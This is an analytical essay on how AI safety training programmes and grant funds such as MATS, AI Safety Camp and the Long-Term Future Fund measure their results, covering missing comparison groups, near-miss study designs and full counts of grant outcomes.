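Much of the information about how agendas ended may be easy to get. Arb Research checked with people involved in most of the agendas it was about to list as silent or inactive, in case it had missed any work. Anyone making such a check could also ask when and why the work stopped.

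## Training programmes and the missing comparison group

Many people who would never appear on a list of organisations or agendas go through a training programme early in their careers. The programme keeps their names and contact details, and usually those of the much larger number of applicants it rejected. The rejected applicants can show what happens to similar people without the training, but none of the best-known AI safety programmes seems to have published a study of them.

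### What 17 programmes publish

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited the published evidence of 17 talent programmes. These included five that Coefficient Giving has praised (MATS, BlueDot Impact, LASR Labs, ERA and the Astra Fellowship), as well as AI Safety Camp, the Talos and Horizon fellowships and Anthropic's fellows programme. The auditor used AI to find each programme's claims about its results, then checked every figure against the live web page. The auditor estimated that at least $70 million had gone into such programmes.

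| What the programme has published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group, control group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome, including overheads | 1 |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort started | 0 |
| Cautions about method alongside the headline figure | 2 |

Every programme that discussed its counterfactual impact had only asked participants about it. The auditor had no stake in any of the programmes but offered to help design better studies, and so had some interest in finding the existing ones weak. However, a single published comparison group would refute the zero in the first row, and the head of MATS did not cite one when he defended his programme at length in the discussion that followed.

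The audit covers only public material, so it leaves out Coefficient Giving's private studies of MATS. The auditor also found that some of the most impressive percentages appeared in recruitment or fundraising material. LASR Labs reported only in recruitment posts that 90 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Talos gave its figure of 70 per cent (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, claimed that 25 per cent of graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without defining an impactful role or saying how many graduates it had. MATS and ARENA, which publish full reports, gave more modest figures and discussed their limitations.

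ARENA teaches machine-learning engineering for safety research, and its report on the autumn 2024 course shows why programmes should choose their outcome measures in advance. ARENA judged the course successful by four criteria, including speeding up participants' move into AI safety. Of 33 participants, four had full-time jobs in the field by the last day, and another 24 were applying or planning to apply. The success rate is 12 per cent if only jobs count and 85 per cent if applying or planning to apply also counts. Participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose during the course, which ARENA took as a sign of impact. Two participants became less confident, and ARENA counted that as a benefit too, because they had tested their fit without committing much. Both interpretations are reasonable, but if a rise and a fall both count in a programme's favour, the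 measure can't show that the programme failed.

### Who gets in, who answers, and what they believe

A survey of alumni can exaggerate a programme's effect in three ways. The programme admits people who were likely to do well anyway, the more successful alumni are more likely to answer, and those who answer have to guess what they would have done without the programme. A higher response rate would help only with the second problem.

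Admission to MATS is highly selective. For its summer 2023 programme, MATS received 461 applications and accepted 69 people for remote training, of whom 60 went on to do research with a mentor. Thirty-three of the 60 applied for an extension and 25 got one, about 5 per cent of the original applicants. MATS chose them based partly on mentors' endorsements and whether they had found funding elsewhere. MATS reported that 61 per cent of the 36 scholars in a later extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months, but those scholars had also been through a similar series of selections.

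Many of them were already on their way into the field. At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its scholars what they would most likely have done otherwise. About 24 per cent said independent alignment research without a mentor, and a further 13 per cent said the same with a mentor. In a survey of earlier alumni, 35 per cent said they would have taken part without any stipend. The auditor took a similar figure in a later MATS report as a sign that the programme might be crediting its training with results that came from its skill at selecting people. That is possible, but willingness to work unpaid is evidence of motivation, and a motivated person may still need a mentor. MATS noted that hindsight might have affected the answers and that survivorship bias did, because anyone who found the stipend too low would never have become an alumnus.

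The bounds for unknown outcomes show how much depends on the people who don't answer. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 and heard from 46 per cent of them. Of those who answered, 78 per cent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. If that percentage covers everyone who answered, the share of all alumni who would say the same is:

worst case = 0.46 × 0.78 = 36 per cent

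best case = 0.36 + 0.54 = 90 per cent

Even 36 per cent would be a respectable result for a short programme if the answers were accurate. But the bounds account only for people who did not answer, not for alumni who misjudge what they would have published. An answer of "possibly" is also a weak claim.

A newer survey has larger gaps. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni responded to MATS, about 28 per cent of the 446 fellows it counted when advertising its summer 2026 programme. They were a somewhat larger share of those who had taken part by the time of the survey. MATS analysed the 106 respondents whose latest cohort was recent enough for it to hold their application data. Between 83 and 100 per cent of each cohort reported working for an AI safety organisation, yet the written summary of the same analysis gives the range as "50–80%+". The analysis doesn't explain the difference, which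 may come from how MATS classified employers.

Some of the cohort percentages are based on very few people. The winter 2023–24 programme had 63 scholars, but only ten respondents had it or its extension as their latest cohort. Nine of the ten worked for an AI safety organisation, so the share for the whole cohort could be anywhere from 14 to 98 per cent. This range is a little too wide, because anyone who returned for a later round would be counted under that one, but the true range would still be very wide.

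MATS's analysis acknowledges that its sample is heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and recommends treating the results as an upper limit on the programme's impact. Even that assumes that the majority who did not respond did no better than those who did. MATS also sent a recruitment notice to a mailing list for language researchers, giving much the same figure as Coefficient Giving's letter, 80 per cent, for alumni who graduated before 2025. If staff looked those alumni up instead of relying on a survey, non-response would matter much less, but the figure would still need a comparison group.

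Participants' own estimates of the counterfactual are the hardest to correct. After the summer 2023 programme, 17 of the 60 scholars answered an optional question about how they would otherwise have spent their time. Nine said "somewhat less usefully" and eight said "much less usefully". ARENA's participants estimated that they would have needed 10.2 weeks to learn the material alone, about twice the length of the course. They may have been right, but none of them had tried learning it alone, and they had just spent weeks with people they liked in a course they rated 9.1 out of 10 for enjoyment.

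A hypothetical example shows how the errors combine. Suppose that 70 of 100 alumni end up working in AI safety and that 55 of them would have done so without the programme, so the true effect is 15 percentage points. Forty of those 70 answer a survey, as do six of the other 30. The programme can then report that 87 per cent of respondents work in the field. If half of the 40 credit the programme with their careers, it can also report that 43 per cent of respondents would not be in the field without it. Even with honest reporting, the second figure is almost three times the true effect.

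### The study that AI Safety Camp commissioned

AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 programmes that has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. It hired Arb Research, which later produced the shallow reviews of research agendas, to do the assessment. The camp started in 2018, runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and, according to the assessment, has never had a grant from a major funder.

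Arb Research looked for participants whose involvement in AI safety had grown markedly after a camp and concluded that 5 to 10 per cent of participants plausibly become researchers through it. The figures in other programmes' recruitment posts are much higher, but most programmes count everyone who now works in the field, while Arb Research tried to count only people for whom the camp had made a difference. It also warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some participants' involvement might have grown markedly without it.

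Uncertainty about how many researchers would have entered the field anyway affects the cost per researcher as much as the range of success rates does. If a camp cost $2,000 per participant (an invented figure) and 5 to 10 per cent of participants became researchers, each new researcher would cost $20,000 to $40,000. If half of those researchers would have entered the field anyway, the cost per additional researcher would double to $40,000–$80,000. Arb Research had no rejected applicants to compare participants with, so it could not directly measure that share.

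One of the camp's organisers also openly discussed the study's conflicts of interest. The camp paid for the study, and one of Arb Research's staff had taken part in early camps. To limit these conflicts, Arb Research gave the main job to an evaluator with no connection to the camp, and the organisers asked for neutral research. The organiser still advised readers to treat the report sceptically and look for unsound premises. A forum critic judged the camp by its papers instead and found only two from 2022 or later, neither at a leading conference. The organiser replied that the camp had never tried to produce papers for such venues, and pointed to about 50 research outputs of other kinds. The two might have avoided this argument by agreeing on a standard before the camps took place.

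According to the auditor, the richest programmes tended to share the fewest details. The head of MATS pointed out that MATS had the most money of the group and tried to share a lot of data. He thought AI Safety Camp had commissioned a study because its fundraising had largely failed, while better-funded programmes had little reason to do so. If he is right, outside evaluations are a selected sample, weighted towards programmes that funders have passed over. Seventeen programmes and one commissioned study are too few to establish a general relationship between wealth and openness, but the incentive he describes is plausible. Funders could change it by making evaluation a condition of large grants.

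### How a near-miss comparison works

A near-miss comparison is between the people just above a selection cutoff and those just below it. If a programme has 30 places, the applicants ranked 25th to 30th probably resemble those ranked 31st to 36th much more than they resemble the average rejected applicant, so a later difference between the two groups is more likely to come from the programme.

This depends on selectors being unable to judge small differences between candidates, which some evidence supports. The forum user LawrenceC collected one senior researcher's earlier and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. On a ten-point scale, the average rating changed by only 0.05, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, so many individuals rose or fell by a point or more. The senior researcher had initially rated the two who later did best "somewhat above average" and "below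 average".

If the changes were independent and roughly bell-shaped, two people who started one point apart would have changed places about 30 per cent of the time, and two who started half a point apart about 40 per cent of the time. The initial ratings were informative, but not much help in ranking people with similar scores. The same person also gave both the initial and later ratings, and may have been reluctant to abandon an early opinion, in which case the true errors were larger than the changes suggest.

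The auditor proposed a version of the comparison that programmes could carry out with records they already hold:

1. Choose the outcome before looking at any data. The auditor suggested full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure.
2. Retrieve the application scores, the cutoff and the decisions. Where two people scored the same application, check how far apart they were, because panel members may mean different things by the same score.
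3. Select applicants within a set distance of the cutoff. People who received an offer and declined it should stay in the admitted group, or the two groups will no longer be comparable.
4. Look up everyone's outcome in the same way, from LinkedIn profiles, staff pages and conference proceedings. Ideally the person doing this should not know who got in.
5. Compare the two groups, and publish the result whichever way it comes out.

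With enough applicants, an analyst can use a regression discontinuity design, which allows for the fact that higher-scoring people tend to do better anyway. Let S be an applicant's score, c the cutoff, and D equal 1 for people at or above the cutoff and 0 for everyone else. The analyst fits:

expected outcome = a + τD + b₁(S − c) + b₂D(S − c)

The terms with b₁ and b₂ allow the lines for rejected and admitted applicants to have different slopes. At the cutoff, S equals c, so those terms are zero and the lines are at a for rejected applicants and a + τ for admitted ones. The jump between the lines, τ, is the estimated effect of admission on someone at the cutoff. Suppose 75 per cent of all admitted applicants and 30 per cent of all rejected applicants end up in the field, a gap of 45 percentage points. If their lines reach the cutoff at 62 and 50 per cent, the estimated effect is 12 points,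 and the rest of the gap comes from selection.

Some programmes have more than one cutoff, and comparing people on either side is more informative at some cutoffs than at others. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's tenth cohort, in summer 2026. After an initial screen, a language model scored applications to the empirical research track, with half the weight on research skills, 35 per cent on technical execution and 15 per cent on soft skills. About 600 people advanced, and individual mentors then ranked the applicants who had chosen them and made about 120 offers. The cut to 600 has plenty of people on either side, but those just above it gained only the chance to be considered by mentors. If 5 per cent of them got a place, and a place improved their prospects by 20 percentage points, the gap at the cutoff would be one percentage point. Comparing the last people each mentor offered a place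 with the next people on that mentor's list would be far more informative.

A programme may also have no old scores to retrieve. The auditor believed that all 17 programmes held them, but MATS didn't review applications centrally until its tenth cohort. In earlier rounds, mentors set their own questions and tasks, and in winter 2023–24 their individual acceptance rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 per cent. Scores from different mentors can't be placed on the same scale, so an analyst would have to compare applicants within each mentor's list and then combine the results.

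Consent is another obstacle. Applicants supplied their data for an admission decision, and studying their careers years later is a different purpose. The auditor recommended either asking them to consent to the new use or documenting a legitimate-interests assessment, the test in European data protection law for using personal data without consent. In either case, the analyst would remove names and report no individual results. Asking past applicants for consent could bias the study, since people who left the field unhappily may be the least likely to agree. For future rounds, a consent checkbox on the application form would largely solve the problem.

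### What science funders found when they followed the rejected

Science funders have records of this kind, and researchers have used them to follow people who narrowly won or lost a grant. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding*, studied applicants for early-career grants in the Netherlands. Over the next eight years, those just above the funding line received more than twice as much research money as those just below it, although reviewers had given them nearly identical scores. This was partly because those who lost became less likely to apply for other grants.

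This finding complicates the near-miss comparison, because being rejected can change a person's career too. Suppose a fellowship narrowly rejects an applicant, who decides she isn't good enough and goes back to her old job. If the fellowship had never existed, she would have kept trying. Comparing her with someone who got in would overstate the fellowship's benefit, because part of the difference between them is harm that the rejection caused. A programme that turns away hundreds of people has reason to find out how common this is.

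Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) found a very different result in *Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact*. They compared junior scientists who had narrowly won or narrowly missed a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health. A near miss was associated with a more than 10 per cent chance of disappearing permanently from the agency's grant system. But the near-miss scientists who continued wrote more highly cited papers, on average, than the narrow winners.

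Survivorship bias did not seem to explain the whole difference, although the weakest of the rejected scientists may have been the ones who gave up. Wang, Jones and Wang tested this by removing the narrow winners with the weakest later records until both groups had lost the same proportion. For example, if each group started with 100 people, and 90 winners and 80 near misses were still active, they would drop the ten worst-performing winners and compare 80 with 80. The near misses still had stronger records, even though this correction is deliberately severe, since some good scientists also quit.

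An AI safety study that compared the quality of people's research would need the same correction, because only those who stayed in the field have research to compare. A study of whether people work in the field at all would not need it, provided that it kept those who left in the sample and counted them as failures. The two grant studies don't contradict each other, because one measured money and the other measured citations. Together they are a good reason not to assume that admission to a competitive programme must help.

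### Disputes over what the comparison would miss

A near-miss comparison estimates the effect on people close to the cutoff, but several people who run programmes think most of the value comes from other participants. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, thought that the three best participants in a group of 15 often mattered more than the other 12 combined. The 15th and 16th candidates might well be interchangeable, but comparing them would not measure the programme's effect on the top three. MATS also expects most of its impact to come from its most promising applicants. Marius Hobbhahn, who had asked in 2022 where all the failed projects were, later said that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation he co-founded, would not exist without MATS. If that is true, one founder could matter more than a great many ordinary placements.

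The auditor replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter AI safety without help, so the programme may make the largest difference to applicants near the cutoff. Neither side has data on this. Part of the dispute depends on how well selectors can identify the best people in advance. The ML4Good commenter could not recall anyone rated in the bottom tenth of an intake who had finished in the top tenth. In LawrenceC's data, one of the two best researchers had started with a below-average rating. If early ratings are that unreliable, some future outstanding researchers will be close to the cutoff, and a large enough near-miss study will include them. The study will miss them if selectors can identify them in advance, but it would still help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60.

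The same commenter questioned whether cutoffs are arbitrary. Some programmes admit everyone who meets an absolute standard and adjust the cohort size accordingly. This need not undermine the comparison and may improve it, because staff who set the standard beforehand can't move it to favour a particular applicant. The comparison is weaker if staff read the applications first and draw the line at a natural gap in quality.

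Small cohorts are a more serious difficulty. If half of the near misses would end up in the field, a study would need about 90 people on each side of the cutoff to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 70 per cent, by the usual statistical standard. Detecting a rise to 60 per cent would take almost 400 on each side. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30, so neither could learn much from a single cohort. The auditor therefore wanted programmes to pool their data, which would give a usable estimate for programmes in general but reveal little about any one of them. Pooling would also show how many of the people rejected by one programme later joined another. Comparing MATS participants with near misses who went to Astra is a fair test of whether MATS is better than Astra, but a poor guide to what happens to people who get no training.

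A small study that found no clear difference could also do harm if readers took it as proof that the programme had failed. The result should include the range of effects that the data can't rule out. For example, an estimate of 5 points with a range from −15 to 25 would be compatible with either a useless programme or a very good one.

Some participants wanted a stronger design, in which MATS would fill one cohort by lottery from its best applicants and track all of them for several years. The head of MATS objected that mentors, who are volunteers, choose their own fellows and would only want to work with the strongest. He also thought that AGI might be only a few years away, which made every cohort valuable, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. The auditor replied that a retrospective comparison doesn't interfere with anyone's choices or make any cohort worse,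 which seems to fully answer the objection about mentors. However, a retrospective study is easier to manipulate than a lottery. One commenter noted that a programme could run the analysis privately and release it only if the result was good. Near-miss studies would then suffer from the bias they were meant to correct, so the auditor also wanted programmes to publicly register the outcome and method before anyone saw the data.

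The head of MATS also objected that the programme mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety sooner, including people who would have arrived eventually. In its alumni survey, 10 per cent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months. Acceleration is a benefit if time is short, and a comparison group would make it easier to measure. An analyst could record how many months each person took to find a first job in the field and compare admitted applicants with those narrowly rejected. Those still looking would be censored cases, which the Kaplan–Meier method can handle.

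None of this would show whether AI safety as a whole gained a worker. If an employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the programme has changed who got the job but added little to the field. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's talent shortages, estimated that research programmes would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and thought that senior mentors, experienced operations staff and grantmakers were in shorter supply. If she is right, a placement rate for junior researchers is weaker evidence of the field's growth than it would have been when few people were applying. The auditor suggested asking hiring managers, at the time of each hire, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. Their answers would also be self-reports, but from people who had seen the alternatives. Programmes may also save employers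 money by screening candidates for them, a benefit that a study of participants' careers would not measure.

The audit prompted one disclosure. ML4Good, which was not among the 17, published an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good says the assessment gives a response rate, allows for alumni who did not answer, includes a full cost per outcome and states its limitations. It also chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, but not before running the bootcamps. The assessment had no comparison group, and ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

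## Counting every grant in a portfolio

A funder can count how many of its grants did what they were supposed to do by looking up what became of every one, and it doesn't need a comparison group. Nuño Sempere did this in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) for the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He spent little time on each grant and published few of his verdicts. But his count is more useful than most success stories in the field because it included projects that few people had heard of since, along with the well-known ones.

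Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum. He worked alone and contacted very few people, partly to save money and partly to see how much an outsider could learn that way. The grants were at least two years old, which gave most grantees time to produce something. He did not have their applications and relied on the fund's published descriptions.

Ozzie Gooen, who had received $20,000 and $70,000 in the two rounds for work on forecasting, suggested the review. Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. He sorted the other 23 into five categories, the top two being "more successful than expected" and "as successful as expected".

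| Result, as Sempere judged it | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 14% |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 | 100% |

Sempere kept the individual verdicts in a private document, which he showed to some of the fund's managers. A few of them found it at least somewhat useful. He thought most grantees had taken reasonable risks, and he worried that a public verdict would hurt them, especially if it was wrong. He published only two verdicts as examples, so readers can check his arithmetic but not most of his judgements.

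### The success rate, recomputed

Sempere described the outcome as "a 30 to 40% success rate" but didn't show how he calculated it. If success means meeting or beating expectations, 11 grants succeeded, and the rate depends on how many grants are counted in the total.

| Grants in the count | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 17 with a verdict | 11 | 65% |
| The 23 reviewed, with unknowns as failures | 11 | 48% |
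| All 28, with unknown and excluded grants as failures | 11 | 39% |
| All 28, with unknown and excluded grants as successes | 22 | 79% |

Sempere's range of "30 to 40%" is lower than nearly all of these figures. He may have meant the share of the money that went to successful grants, which was 41 per cent, or the share of grants with a verdict that beat expectations, which was 35 per cent (six grants). A reader who saw only his range would probably assume that most of the grants had failed, although he judged only six of the 23 to have fallen short.

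The highest single estimate, 65 per cent, leaves out everyone Sempere couldn't trace. The bounds of 39 and 79 per cent cover all 28 grants, but they are 40 percentage points apart because 11 of the grants have no verdict.

Sempere was at first inclined to treat a grantee's silence as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. That work may not have met expectations, but its existence makes it less likely that all the silent grantees failed.

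When the excluded grants are counted, 39 per cent of the grants and 48 per cent of the money have no verdict, so the success rate measured in dollars could be anywhere from 33 to 81 per cent. The six grants with very little information averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for those with a verdict. With so few grants, one or two large ones could explain the difference.

Even the list of grants is uncertain. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) reports four grantees but lists five grants, worth $95,500. For the next round, fund managers recommended 23 grants, worth $923,150, in *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019). The fund paid 21 of them, worth $875,150, according to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), and private donors paid for the other two. Sempere's total of 28 matches the number of recommendations across both rounds, so he seems to have included the two that the fund never paid. But his dollar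 total is $20,000 lower than the recommendations, and outsiders can't trace the difference without the names. Removing the two unpaid grants would put the worst case between 35 and 42 per cent, depending on how he had graded them.

These figures have two other limits as evidence about AI safety. Only about 16 of the 28 grants concerned AI, judging by the fund's one-line descriptions. The others included grants for a biosecurity summit and research on the psychology of effective altruism. The sample is also small. Even if the missing grants were just like the others, using 11 successes out of 17 to predict how the same managers' next grants would turn out gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 41 to 83 per cent.

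### What "as expected" measures

When a reader asked Sempere whose expectations he meant, he replied that he judged each grant by whether it had achieved the purpose in the fund's rationale, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. That is a sensible way to compare a summer school with a mathematical research project, but it doesn't measure impact. His two published examples show how much a grant's success by this standard can differ from its impact.

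One was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles for his videos about AI safety. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at 7 cents a view and thought that even 30 cents would be cheap. He graded the grant "more successful than expected". He noted that its value probably depended on whether viewers became researchers or donors, or whether the videos changed society more broadly, but nobody had measured these effects.

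The other was $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Sempere found it hard to evaluate without knowing Russian and relied largely on the organiser, who said that the grant kept the centre going until 2020, when it became financially independent, and that the centre then moved online and attracted 100 to 120 registrations a week. Sempere thought the case for the grant's impact was about as strong as it had been three years earlier and graded it "as successful as expected", so a grant could count as a success without any new evidence that it had done good.

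Once a grant's result is known, it is also hard to reconstruct what people expected of it. Sempere found that grantees who had already done similar work did significantly better. When a reader asked which research grants had gone badly, he said they seemed to have had less well-defined plans, but admitted he might think so because they had not succeeded. Grading the clarity of the plans in the original applications, before looking up any results, would have removed that doubt.

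### A critic's choice of one bad grant

The $100,000 video game about the stop-button problem came from the same fund, but it entered public discussion through *Review of Past Grants* (2024), by a forum user who had looked through the EA Funds grants database out of curiosity and picked one grant to write about. The user chose it because the recipient was a company rather than an individual. The company had released one earlier game, a city-building simulator that it had since abandoned. The user asked whether the money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives instead.

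The fund manager who had evaluated the application replied that the grant was bad in retrospect, but that the fund had made it when money was unusually plentiful, partly because of FTX, and good projects were extremely hard to find. He added that $100,000 pays for only two to five months of engineering work at market salaries, and that most early-stage software ventures produce nothing. Another manager believed the creator had put in the promised hours.

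The user was right about this grant, but one grant is almost no evidence of how often the fund fails. The LTFF has made more than 820 grants. If only one in ten had failed, a critic would still have at least 82 failures to choose from. The visibility formula also applies when failures are more visible than successes. Someone who noticed failures three times as readily as successes would see a true success rate of 50 per cent as 25 per cent.

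Evaluators might have disagreed even about a finished game. Participants in the discussion disagreed about an existing game, about an AI that makes paperclips, which attracted more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. Someone who worked at the LTFF knew of nobody who had gone into technical AI safety because of it, and put its traceable long-term impact at about zero. Another participant knew several people who had picked up safety ideas from it, and guessed that it had very likely been worth more than $100,000. They had the same public information about the game but would have put it in different categories.

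### Two counts that began with a complete list

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences have shown how much a complete list can change an apparent success rate. A drug company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States has to register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose staff review the results, including unfavorable ones. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used these records to follow 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

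| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have found 51 trials, of which 48, or 94 per cent, seemed positive. The FDA judged only 51 per cent of all 74 trials positive. Missing trials account for about half of this difference. The rest came from 11 trials whose published conclusions were more favourable than the FDA's. If the journals had reported those 11 as the FDA judged them, 37 of the 51 published trials, or 73 per cent, would have seemed positive. An AI safety project can also look more successful than it was when its founders describe what they achieved and leave out what they had planned, so a fair count has to record the original aim.

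In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) studied a group of experiments that looks more like a grant portfolio. A US programme called Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences holds a competition among researchers and runs the winners' experiments on large survey samples. Franco and colleagues searched for the results of 221 of these experiments and emailed researchers whose results they couldn't find. Researchers had published about 60 per cent of the experiments that gave strong results but only about 20 per cent of those that gave null results (no clear effect), so a/b is about 3.

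Most of the missing experiments had never reached a journal. About 65 per cent of those with null results had not been written up. Franco and colleagues emailed the researchers to ask why, which no search of published papers could have revealed. Of the 26 who gave detailed answers, 15 had abandoned the project because they thought nobody would publish a null result.

A count of AI safety grants can't be as precise as either study. The antidepressant trials used similar measures of depression, and every survey experiment produced data that someone could analyse, but an LTFF grant might pay for a conference, a year of mathematics or a community centre. An evaluator can still check whether the work took place and met its stated aim, which would give donors more information than they have now.

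### The lists that funders already publish

EA Funds' *Grants Database* contains 1,591 grants made by all four funds between 2017 and 2025. Anyone can download the whole list or filter it by fund, date, grantee or size, but it has no field for results.

The LTFF's share of the list is nearly complete because the fund is closing. Its managers announced in August 2026 that they were stepping back, and EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The LTFF had given away just under $35 million by then, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026). An evaluator could therefore follow up on nearly all of its grants now, while the people who made the decisions are still easy to find.

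Some grants are missing from the public list. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, reporting on a period that ended in April 2023, counted 327 grants worth $12.16 million. Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish a report on their grants. That is 12 per cent of the money and, if each grantee had one grant, 16 per cent of the grants. On that assumption, an outsider working from the public list would start with a gap of 16 percentage points between the lowest and highest possible success rates, because the missing grants could all have failed or all have succeeded.

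The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away larger sums, mostly to organisations. It recommended $34.33 million in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 recipients by subject, based on a brief look at their websites, and estimates that about 86 per cent of the money was for AI.

These lists are harder to turn into a success rate. In an earlier round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the purpose of nearly every grant as "general support", so an evaluator has no specific aim to check. That round included $288,000 for the Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025, and the list has no place to record the closure. Some of the money in 2025 was pledged to match outside donations up to a limit, so an organisation may receive less than the list suggests. The fund described its list for another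 round as containing "most of" the final recommendations. An evaluator would need the fund's records of actual payments.

Lundin says the Transformative AI Fund will publish quarterly reports with totals by subject, grant size and "impact assessment", and that these totals will include private grants. Reporting totals would meet the main objection to publishing results, which is that it exposes individuals. Whether readers can calculate a usable success rate from the reports will depend on how the fund defines impact and whether the totals show how many grants have unknown results.

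### A procedure for a full count

Sempere's review, the two studies and the faults in the funders' lists suggest the following steps.

1. Fix the list. Take every grant the funder paid in a set period from its payment records, including private grants, and do not add or remove any after seeing results.
2. Record each grant's stated aim from the application, and decide what would count as meeting it.
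3. Search for each result for a fixed amount of time, then write to every grantee, including those whose results seem obvious. Trace a random sample of those who don't reply.
4. Have two people grade each grant separately, and ask a third to settle disagreements.
5. Keep the unknowns in the count, and give the worst and best cases by number of grants and by money.
6. Publish the totals and the definitions behind them, without names.

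A grant's aim can be hard to record. In November 2018 the LTFF gave MIRI $40,000 to pursue the new research directions it had just announced. Two years later MIRI's executive director wrote that this work had largely failed, so the grant did not achieve its stated aim. MIRI received another $50,000 in April 2019 as an unrestricted donation. An evaluator can't grade that grant by the outcome of the same research alone, because MIRI could have spent the money on anything.

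A grantee's aim can also differ from the funder's reason for paying. In EA Funds' report on the April 2019 round, one manager recommended $30,000 for a doctoral student's research on limiting the side effects of AI systems. The manager doubted that the research would make much progress on the central problems, and was backing the way the student worked. A finished thesis with little influence would have met the student's aim without contradicting the manager's prediction. In the November report, a $10,000 grant to Ought was made partly to show applicants what sort of organisation the fund liked, and the fund achieved that aim as soon as it announced the grant. An evaluator should record the grantee's aim and the funder's reason, and grade them separately.

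Some funders may already hold assessments that nobody has collected. The fund said MIRI researchers would assess the quality of the work funded by three other grants of $30,000 in April 2019. An evaluator could begin by asking what those researchers concluded.

One participant in the 2024 discussion suggested automatically emailing grantees what they had written in their applications and asking how well they had met their objectives. A person would check a random sample of the answers to encourage honesty. Another participant doubted that self-assessments would be trustworthy and preferred an outside evaluator, even one who checked only whether each project had taken place. An evaluator could use the emails to find work that a search had missed, and the outside check to decide whether that work met its aim.

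Using two raters would have helped with Sempere's excluded grants, because a second person without the same conflicts could have judged them. It would also show whether the definitions are clear enough for different people to apply. A common measure of this is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call half of 100 grants successful and agree on 80 of them. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agreed no more often than expected by chance. If kappa is low, the evaluator should write better definitions before publishing any success rate.

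Leaving out names does not always protect grantees. The size of each LTFF grant is public, and some amounts are distinctive, so a category's exact dollar total can reveal who is in it. Readers can identify at least one grantee's category from Sempere's totals. Rounding the totals to the nearest $10,000 would hide most such clues without making them less useful. Combining several rounds would also help, because Sempere's smallest categories held only three grants each.

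### What a count would cost

People in the 2024 discussion suggested spending 2 to 8 per cent of the LTFF's budget on evaluation, though the person who suggested 8 per cent warned that donors might not like it. For everything the fund has given away, that would be $700,000 to $2.8 million, or roughly $850 to $3,400 per grant.

A funder could spend much less by evaluating a random sample. Evaluating 100 of the 820 grants at $3,400 each would cost $340,000, or about 1 per cent of what the fund gave away. If the evaluator got an answer for every sampled grant, the estimated success rate would be accurate to within about 9 percentage points. The same money spread over all 820 grants would allow about $400 each, which might pay for a search and an email but little more. The sample is probably better value, because unknown results widened Sempere's range much more than a 9-point sampling error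 would, and tracing silent grantees takes time.

When Sempere's review appeared, the head of EA Funds suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that received more than 120 karma on the EA Forum, whatever it concluded. They wanted to avoid rewarding people for saying what the fund hoped to hear, and acknowledged that people could game the system. The scheme would also reward evaluators for surprising their readers, because a post about one absurd grant will usually attract more votes than a table of 300 grants that mostly went as planned. A funder would do better to commission a count of every grant in advance and agree to publish the totals however they turn out.

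Outside evaluators have had trouble starting even when they have money. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, reports in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it approached eight grantmakers and charity evaluators working on catastrophic risks. Only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready for evaluation that year. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund in 2027, once the new fund has made enough grants to assess.

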